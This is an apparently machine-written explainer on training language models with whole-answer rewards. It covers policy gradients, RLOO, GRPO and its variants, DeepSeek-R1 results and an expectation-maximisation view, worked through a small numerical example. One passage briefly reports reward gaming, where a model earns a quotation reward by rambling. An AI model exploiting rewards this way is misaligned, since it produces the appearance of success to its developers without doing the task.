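# Training language models on whole-answer rewards: policy-gradient and expectation-maximisation methods

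## What does it mean to train a language model on a reward for a whole answer?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for particular uses. In one kind of fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a complete answer to a prompt, and a program or a second network gives that answer a single score. The training algorithm then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer and, increasingly since 2025, to improve its mathematics and programming.

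### From token probabilities to expected reward

Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already drawn, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this product and treat the model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each factor comes from a softmax. The network computes a real number for each possible token, exponentiates it and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. Every factor therefore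 varies smoothly with the network's weights. Training code usually works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

We use one small example throughout. For one prompt, the model can give only three answers: A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are right and earn 1 each. Suppose that each answer has two tokens and that B and C share their first. The model picks the shared token with probability 0.3, then completes B with probability 2/3 or C with probability 1/3. The probability of B is therefore the product 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

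The reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives two examples, comparing a mathematical result with a known solution and running a test suite on a program. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. In the basic version of the experiment, the verifier gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was 117 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. Models can sometimes exploit rewards of this kind. When Clay and colleagues rewarded a model for producing a certain film quotation anywhere in its output, they had to add a length penalty because a model could otherwise get the reward by rambling. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it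 describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy.

No program can check whether a summary reads well, so for such tasks developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its training data are usually people's comparisons of answers. Under the standard assumption, given in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer scores 2 points higher.

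Whatever its source, the reward r(x, y) belongs to the finished answer, and the goal of training is to raise its average, the expected reward J. For a single prompt,

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y,

and with many prompts J is the average of this sum over them. In the running example J = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. When rewards are 0 or 1, J is simply the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

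### Why the gradient does not pass through a sample

J is a smooth function of the model's weights. If there were only three possible answers, one could differentiate each answer's probability, multiply by that answer's reward and add up the results to get the gradient of J, then follow it to increase J. But a language model has too many possible answers for this, so training has to rely on a small sample of them. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) considers a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which gives between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences.

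Sampling prevents backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, from carrying a useful gradient from the reward to the weights. Backpropagation works backwards from a final number through operations that each have a derivative, but a sampled answer is a fixed string. If the weights change by a tiny amount and the random draw stays the same, the model almost always produces the same string and earns the same reward, so the derivative is zero. At the rare points where a token changes, the reward jumps and has no derivative. Many scores would block backpropagation even without sampling, such as test suites and BLEU (a measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation). A reward model is a differentiable network, but this alone does not solve the problem, because its input is still a string of discrete tokens.

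One way round the problem is to make the choice of words smooth. Ranzato and colleagues fed the network a weighted blend of its most probable words instead of a single word. This let gradients pass through the choice of words, but in translation it gained only 0.03 BLEU points over ordinary training. The method still used a word-by-word loss, so the experiment did not cleanly test differentiating a whole-answer score. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) later reported improvements from blending similar words. The alternative that prevailed keeps the answer discrete and estimates the gradient of J from the rewards and log-probabilities of sampled answers, as the REINFORCE algorithm does.

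Training therefore depends on which answers the model happens to produce. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the REINFORCE estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. In the running example, a batch of four answers consists entirely of A with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and the model learns nothing from such a batch. Clay and colleagues observed the same problem with the film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started near 0.5% never learned it. Because those two models also differ in size, altered versions of the same base models provide cleaner evidence. Versions that had already trained on the quotation learned it quickly, and versions in which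 the experimenters had suppressed it failed to learn it.

### Given answers and sampled answers

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search because someone supplies an answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss −log π(y | x), which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Calculating this loss doesn't require sampling from the model, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient.

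Training on a supplied answer has a different optimum from training on a reward. Suppose a teacher supplies answer B. The loss starts at −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 and reaches zero only when B has probability 1, which leaves no probability for C, although C is just as correct. J reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as A has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between B and C. Training on a reward therefore lets the model keep any correct answer it already has, but doesn't encourage it to keep more than one.

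Ranzato and colleagues also criticised supervised training because the model learns to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, so errors can build up. They call this exposure bias. An earlier remedy mixed the model's own words into the input but kept the reference sentence as the target, so the target could be wrong for the words the model had produced. In their example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", so the target for the next position is "walk" again. Scoring the finished sentence does not require the model's words to line up with the reference position by position.

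Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current policy, the model whose weights are being updated, and off-policy when they come from a different model or an older version of the same one. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is off-policy. Reward training often begins each round on-policy and becomes off-policy as the weights change. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sampled a batch of answers and made four passes over it, with one update per pass. Only the first update was on-policy, because it changed the weights from those of the sampling policy, the version of the model that had written the batch.

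### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same answers,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The following table compares the starting policy of the running example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with three policies that training might produce.

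| New probabilities of A, B, C | J | KL(new ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.20 | infinite |

For the second row, KL(new ‖ start) is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.7) + 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.2) + 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.1), or −0.04 + 0.79 + 0.39. This is an average over the new policy's answers, so A has little effect because it is now rare. KL(start ‖ new) averages over the starting policy's answers, seven in ten of which are A, so making A rare increases it greatly. KL(new ‖ start) is large when the new policy often gives answers that the starting policy almost never gave, and KL(start ‖ new) is large when the new policy almost never gives answers that the starting policy often gave.

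Methods that train on rewards use both directions of the KL divergence. Many of them subtract from the reward a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the starting model. Huang and colleagues write that penalty as KL(current ‖ reference), an average log ratio over the current policy's own answers. Belomestny and colleagues use KL(old ‖ new) for a trust region, which limits how far one round of updates may go. These directions are chosen partly for convenience, because the samples come from the first distribution in each case, which makes the average easy to estimate. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy on a set of answers, which is the same as minimising KL(data ‖ model). Zhu and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning method that uses this direction to fit the model to a reweighted target distribution.

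### One choice or a chain of choices

So far we have treated the whole answer as a single choice from a very large set. In reinforcement learning, this setting is called a contextual bandit. The model is given a situation (the prompt), takes one action (the whole answer) and receives one reward, and the episode ends. We can also treat every token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, each action appends a token, and the reward stays at zero until the answer ends. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions.

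The two views give every answer the same probability, so J is the same under both. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that treating an answer as a chain of token choices is unnecessary, because appending a token has a fully predictable result and no real reward arrives before the end. They compared a method that treats the answer as one action with a similar one that works token by token, using GPT-4 to judge each method's outputs against reference answers. On summaries, the whole-answer method beat the reference in 70.7% of comparisons and the token method in 70.4%. On dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 55.3% and 52.3%. The margins are small, and answers in the Llama dialogue runs averaged fewer than 50 tokens, so the results show that the chain was unnecessary in these tests but provide little evidence about long answers. Work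 from 2026, including that of Huang and colleagues, still uses the whole-answer view for single-turn problems, but Clay and colleagues note that a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices.

The chain adds a value for unfinished answers. In the running example, the expected reward is 0.3 before the first token. It rises to 1 if the model picks the token that B and C share and falls to 0 if it picks A's, and the second token changes nothing. A method that uses these values could give all the credit to the first token, whereas one that uses only the final score gives both tokens equal credit. The whole-answer view assumes that nothing outside the model intervenes midway. Once a person replies or a tool returns a result, the next state depends on more than the model's choice.

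### From translation scores to verifiers

Whole-answer training of neural text generators developed through work on translation and summarisation. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a randomly initialised network, so they first trained the network on reference sentences. They then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it backwards until it covered the whole sentence. BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73. Researchers have continued to start from a model that can already write. However, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, mentions a system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up when people judged the translations. Ziegler and colleagues based the reward on human judgement instead of a formula. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations,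 trained a reward model on the choices and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against it. When the model was trained with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its stylistic continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarisation models, trained with 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

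*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes learning from preferences this way, with a reward model first and reinforcement learning second. Since 2025, a second approach has developed alongside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model with rewards that a program can verify, which removes the need for human ratings. The reward in such systems can be very sparse. Clay and colleagues note that in DeepSeek-R1, the company's 2025 reasoning model, a long chain of reasoning received no reward unless it ended in exactly the right answer. Learned judges are still used in some systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) points to recent training pipelines in which either a verifier or a generative reward model, a language model acting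 as judge, scores the entire response.

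## How does a policy gradient turn one score into an update?

Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward J from a few sampled answers and their scores. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Williams (1992). Later methods, including the one behind DeepSeek-R1, keep its basic form and mainly change the number that multiplies each answer's gradient.

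### Deriving REINFORCE

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and leave the prompt x out of the notation. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change when we differentiate J:

∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y), summed over all possible answers y.

Sampling from the model can estimate an average in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability, and this sum does not yet have that form. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) × ∇ log π(y), a step that Belomestny and colleagues call the log-derivative trick:

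∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y).

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) × ∇ log π(y) over the model's own answers. To estimate it, the training code samples some answers, scores them, uses backpropagation to find the gradient of each answer's log-probability, multiplies each gradient by the answer's score and averages the results. The reward is used only as a number, so it can come from something with no derivative, such as a test suite.

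Supervised fine-tuning on a supplied answer y also follows the gradient of log π(y). REINFORCE therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. Because log π(y) is a sum over tokens, every token in an answer gets the same weight, whether or not it helped.

In the running example, treat each answer as a single choice with its own logit, the number that goes into the softmax. Raising the logit of answer k changes log π(y) at a rate of 1 − π(k) if y is k, and −π(k) otherwise. A sample of B, with its reward of 1, gives an estimate of (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) for the logits of A, B and C. A sample of C gives (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), and a sample of A gives zero because its reward is zero. Averaging these estimates, weighted by the probabilities of A (0.7), B (0.2) and C (0.1), gives the true gradient, (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07). The formula π(k) × (r(k)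 − J) gives the same numbers; for A, it gives 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21.

A step of size 1 along this gradient changes the probabilities to about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12 and raises J from 0.30 to 0.37. B and C are equally correct, but B's gradient is twice as large because the model samples B twice as often. The ratio of B's probability to C's grows from 2 to about 2.15, so even the exact gradient raises the probability of the more common correct answer by a larger factor.

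### Why a baseline costs nothing on average

No single sample in the example looks much like the true gradient. Seven samples in ten give zero, and the others give numbers several times too large. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and multiply by r(y) − b, the advantage. On average, the subtracted part contributes

Σ π(y) × b × ∇ log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇(Σ π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0,

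since the probabilities always add up to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the same proof token by token. In their version the baseline may depend on the prompt and on earlier tokens, but not on the token whose gradient it multiplies. The proof also needs the answers to be on-policy; otherwise the terms no longer cancel without a correction.

If b is set to the expected reward, 0.3, a sample of A now has an advantage of −0.3 and gives (−0.09, 0.06, 0.03), which points in the right direction. Samples of B and C give (−0.49, 0.56, −0.07) and (−0.49, −0.14, 0.63). The average is still (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07), but the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, falls from 0.29 to 0.12. A poor baseline can increase the variance, and b = 2 would raise it to 0.69. The expected reward is popular because it is easy to estimate, but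 it is not the best possible baseline. Here, a baseline of about 0.79 would bring the variance below 0.01.

The choice of how to estimate the baseline depends mostly on how much computation and memory each method needs. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a moving average of all rewards seen so far in training, which requires almost no extra computation. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) compares three other options. The first, an average over all the prompts in a batch, needs only one answer per prompt but is inaccurate for individual prompts. If the model solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, the shared baseline is 0.5, and a routine success on the easy prompt gets an advantage of 0.5 when 0.1 would be appropriate. The gradient is still correct on average, but noisier. The second option is a value model, a separate network that predicts the reward. It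 can fit each prompt but has to be trained and stored. The third is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward.

### Leaving one answer out

An average over a group of answers has a small flaw as a baseline, because it includes the reward of the very answer it is meant to judge. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, avoids this by comparing each answer with the mean of the others. For k answers to one prompt,

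advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Each answer's advantage is its score minus a baseline, which is the average score of the other seven. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.286. The baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

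Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with other methods on summaries and dialogue. They fine-tuned two base models, Pythia and Llama, using reward models trained on human preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer to the reference answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method at the time, uses a value model and limits the size of each update.

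| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat the moving average in all three settings, but it had to generate more answers per prompt. Going from two answers to four helped in two settings and hurt in one. PPO's very low score with Llama is probably not due to the choice of estimator alone, because the PPO-trained model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. Since these 2024 results, the dominant method for training with verifiers and long mathematical answers has been a close relative of RLOO.

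### GRPO and the standard deviation

That relative is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its designers wanted to get rid of PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

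advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

With 2 correct answers out of 8, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantage is 1.732 for each correct answer and −0.577 for each incorrect one. This standard deviation uses the sum of squared deviations divided by 8, which is the convention in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) and in the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some software divides by 7, which gives advantages of 1.620 and −0.540.

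Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division, along with a second division by answer length. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

| Method | Baseline | Divisor | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | mean of the other 7 | none | 0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | mean of all 8 | standard deviation | 1.732 | −0.577 |
| Dr. GRPO | mean of all 8 | none | 0.75 | −0.25 |

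In every row, a correct answer counts three times as much as a wrong one, in the opposite direction. So for a single question with answers of equal length, the three methods differ only in the size of the step. The Dr. GRPO numbers are exactly 7/8 of the RLOO numbers, and Liu and colleagues show that the factor is always (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers. Including an answer's own reward in the baseline, as Dr. GRPO does, therefore only shrinks the step, and a slightly larger learning rate makes the two methods the same.

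The standard deviation matters once a batch contains several questions. If 4 of 8 answers are correct, it is 0.5 and GRPO doubles the plain advantages. If only 1 is correct, it is 0.331 and GRPO triples them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions get extra weight. For large groups, the average update for one question is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximises that quantity instead of J. Going from 1% to 2% correct raises it about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. A developer who cares about hard questions may like that, but going from 98% to 99% raises it just as much as going from 1% to 2%.

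Dividing by the standard deviation has the benefit of making the advantages independent of the reward's scale. Doubling every reward doubles the RLOO advantages but doesn't change the GRPO ones. The drawback is that the division can magnify tiny differences between a reward model's scores. If half the answers in a group score 0.50 and half score 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, even if the difference is noise. One compromise is to standardise over the whole batch, so that all questions share one divisor. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) does this to reduce instability when groups are small.

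### DeepSeek-R1

In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model scored them. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) dropped both the supervised stage and the reward model. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, with rule-based rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

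The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. Combining 16 answers per problem raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so the released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further rounds of supervised and reinforcement learning. It scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%.

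R1-Zero showed that a score on the final answer can be enough to greatly improve reasoning when the starting model is strong. It is less clear how much of the reasoning was new. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to re-examine its work, which Guo and colleagues described as an "aha moment". But when Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions, they found a good deal of this self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. They also found that nearly half of R1-Zero's self-reflecting responses were no more accurate than its other responses. Part of the increase in length came because the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

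### Dividing by the length of the answer

Liu and colleagues suspected another cause of growing length. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's advantage is effectively divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers from the group above, both with an advantage of −0.577, have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Each token gets a weight of −0.00577 in the short answer and −0.000577 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. This favours longer answers when the model is wrong. When it is right, short answers get the stronger push per token. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the effect on wrong answers dominates.

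Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, with each method on MATH questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with GRPO but stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

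Liu and colleagues' best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024, comes from a separate run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. It is weak evidence about the estimator, because there was no matching GRPO run and 43.3% is only 13 of 30 problems. The average over the five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4%, but the untrained model already reached 38.2% without the prompt template. The starting model also mattered a great deal. Dr. GRPO raised the average of Llama-3.2-3B from 3.3% to only 6.8%, but raised that of a version with extra mathematical pretraining from 0.14% to 20.7%.

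Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers. However, the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*, so the explanation works only if the training code divided by length anyway. This is plausible, because Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula does not divide by length either, and all five divided by it in their code. They guess that the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

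Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. They had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-answer average penalised too weakly. With either fix, long answers influence the update more than short ones, so a few very long answers can dominate it.

### When every answer gets the same score

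If all 8 answers are wrong or all 8 are correct, each reward equals the group mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update in GRPO, Dr. GRPO or RLOO. (GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, so the code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) Plain REINFORCE still makes each answer in an all-correct group more likely.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability that a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. In the running example, with p = 0.3 and 8 answers, this is about 6%. If the model solves a question 1% or 99% of the time, it is 85% even with 16 answers. More of each batch is wasted as training goes on and the model learns to answer more questions reliably. Yu and colleagues found that the share of questions with only correct answers rose steadily during training.

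Their response was dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so removing them does not change its direction on average. Each batch contains more useful groups, which makes the update larger and less noisy.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with 512 questions per batch and 16 answers per question, and averaged the AIME 2024 scores over 32 repetitions. Plain GRPO reached 30%, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. They then added their changes one at a time. The score rose to 36% when they ignored answers that hit the length limit, 38% with a looser upper limit on updates, 41% with a gradual penalty for excessive length, and 42% with equal weight for all tokens. Dynamic sampling,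 added last, gave the largest single gain and brought the score to 50%. Because the changes accumulated in a fixed order, the experiment does not show what dynamic sampling would do alone. The extra sampling did not lengthen training much, since the model needed fewer steps.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling does not help with the hardest questions. When every question gets the same number of answers, the hard ones rarely yield a correct answer, so dynamic sampling usually discards them and training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has the same problem because it gets no gradient from groups with no correct answer. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of answers per question, which can be combined with dynamic sampling.

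*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result, with no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with 8 answers per question. But the filter it describes can remove the correct answers to a question and keep the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues keep or discard all the answers to a question together, so the result may not apply to their method.

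### Comparing the estimators directly

Most of these experiments change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the estimator matters. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although its main subject is the reward. It uses both GRPO and RLOO to train a model to write programs, and compares a reward of 1 for passing every test with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed.

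Under RLOO, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved 41.0% of problems on the first attempt and 58.8% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 40.8% and 57.1% for the fractional reward. The fractional reward had no lasting benefit under GRPO either, although it sped up early learning more than it did under RLOO. The suggested explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which is small when almost no program passes every test. The division then magnifies the small differences between programs that pass a few tests and programs that pass none.

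*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on its authors' own training runs rather than a controlled test, also describes the difference between RLOO and GRPO as modest at reasonable group sizes. It recommends starting with plain GRPO, switching to Dr. GRPO's normalisation if answers keep getting longer or easy prompts dominate, and adding dynamic sampling if more and more groups have uniform rewards and the task can't be made easier. The modest difference fits the arithmetic, because for one question with answers of equal length, RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a scale factor.

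## How does expectation-maximisation use the same score?

Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses scores to update the model in two alternating steps. The E-step reweights sampled answers according to their rewards, and the M-step fits the model to the weighted answers by supervised learning. Statisticians developed EM for problems where a relevant quantity is unobserved. Dayan and Hinton (1997) applied it to rewards in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, and later language-model methods build on their formulation.

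### Treating success as an observed event

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, we can treat r(y) as the probability of an event called success, given that the model has written answer y. With a verifier, success means that the answer is correct. Before the model writes anything, the probability of success is Σ π(y) × r(y), which is the expected reward J.

Now suppose we learn that success occurred, but not which answer led to it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer:

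q*(y) = π(y) × r(y) / J.

In the running example, J is 0.3. The wrong answer, A, gets 0.7 × 0 / 0.3 = 0. The correct answers, B and C, get 0.2 × 1 / 0.3 = 2/3 and 0.1 × 1 / 0.3 = 1/3, so they keep their 2-to-1 ratio.

To make success more probable, EM raises log J. The sum over all answers sits inside the logarithm, where it is hard to handle, so EM works with a lower bound that has the logarithm inside the sum. For any distribution q over answers,

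log J = log Σ q(y) × [π(y) × r(y) / q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) × log[π(y) × r(y) / q(y)] = L(π, q),

where the sums cover the answers to which q gives some probability. The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. As Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, shows, the gap between log J and L is exactly KL(q ‖ q*). If q puts all its weight on B, for instance, L is ln 0.2 = −1.61 and log J is ln 0.3 = −1.20. The gap of 0.41 is the KL divergence between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2/3, 1/3).

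EM raises L by changing q and the model in turn:

- **E-step.** Hold the model fixed and choose the q that maximises L. The best choice is q*, because it reduces the gap to zero.
- **M-step.** Hold q fixed and change the model to increase L. Only π(y) depends on the weights, so this means increasing Σ q(y) × log π(y), which is supervised fine-tuning on answers weighted by q. (The gradient at the start of this step is REINFORCE's gradient divided by J.)

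No one can compute q* over every possible answer, so the training code samples answers from the model and weights each by its reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the code fine-tunes the model only on the correct answers. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### Why exact steps never lower the expected reward

The proof takes one line. Let q be the result of the E-step for the old model. Then

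log J(new) ≥ L(new, q) ≥ L(old, q) = log J(old).

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound for any model and any q. The second holds because the M-step did not reduce L. The final equality holds because the E-step closed the gap for the old model. Any improvement in L is enough, so the M-step does not have to find the best model.

If a partial M-step moves the running example from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), L rises by 2/3 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 1/3 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.61. J doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, so log J rises by 0.69, more than L, which is consistent with the proof. A complete M-step would copy q exactly and take J to 1 in one round. Real training does not get that far, because the same weights must produce answers to many prompts and each round uses only a few answers to each.

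L can fall even when J rises. Moving to (0.4, 0.59, 0.01) also doubles J, but it lowers L by about 0.05 because it leaves almost no probability on C, which has a third of q's weight.

With several prompts, the way the E-step normalises the weights determines which average the proof guarantees will not fall. Xu treats each prompt and answer as one combined outcome and normalises over all such pairs, so the guarantee applies to the average reward. A prompt that the model solves 90% of the time then gets nine times the total weight of one that it solves 10% of the time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the steps for one prompt at a time. If each prompt's weights sum to 1, as that derivation suggests, the guarantee applies to the average of log J over the prompts. This average can rise while the average reward falls. For example, if the success rates on two prompts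 change from 90% and 10% to 50% and 20%, their product rises from 0.09 to 0.10, so the average logarithm rises, but the average success rate falls from 50% to 35%.

### Exponential weights

A reward cannot serve as a probability if it is negative, and many are. A reward model may return −3 for one answer and 12 for another. The usual solution is to make the probability of success proportional to exp(r/η), where η is a positive number called the temperature. The E-step then gives

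q(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y)/η) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(y) × exp(r(y)/η) over all answers. With η = 0.5 in the running example, the exponential is 1 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B and C. The products are 0.70, 1.48 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum of 2.92 gives 0.240, 0.507 and 0.253. The wrong answer now keeps some of its weight. Other temperatures give the following results.

| η | A | B | C | KL(q ‖ π) |
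|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.45 |
| 1.10 | 0.485 | 0.343 | 0.172 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.229 | 0.115 | 0.004 |

The formula approaches the plain E-step at a low temperature and leaves the policy almost unchanged at a high one. It also gives the q that maximises the average reward minus η × KL(q ‖ π), so η sets how heavily this objective penalises moving away from the current policy.

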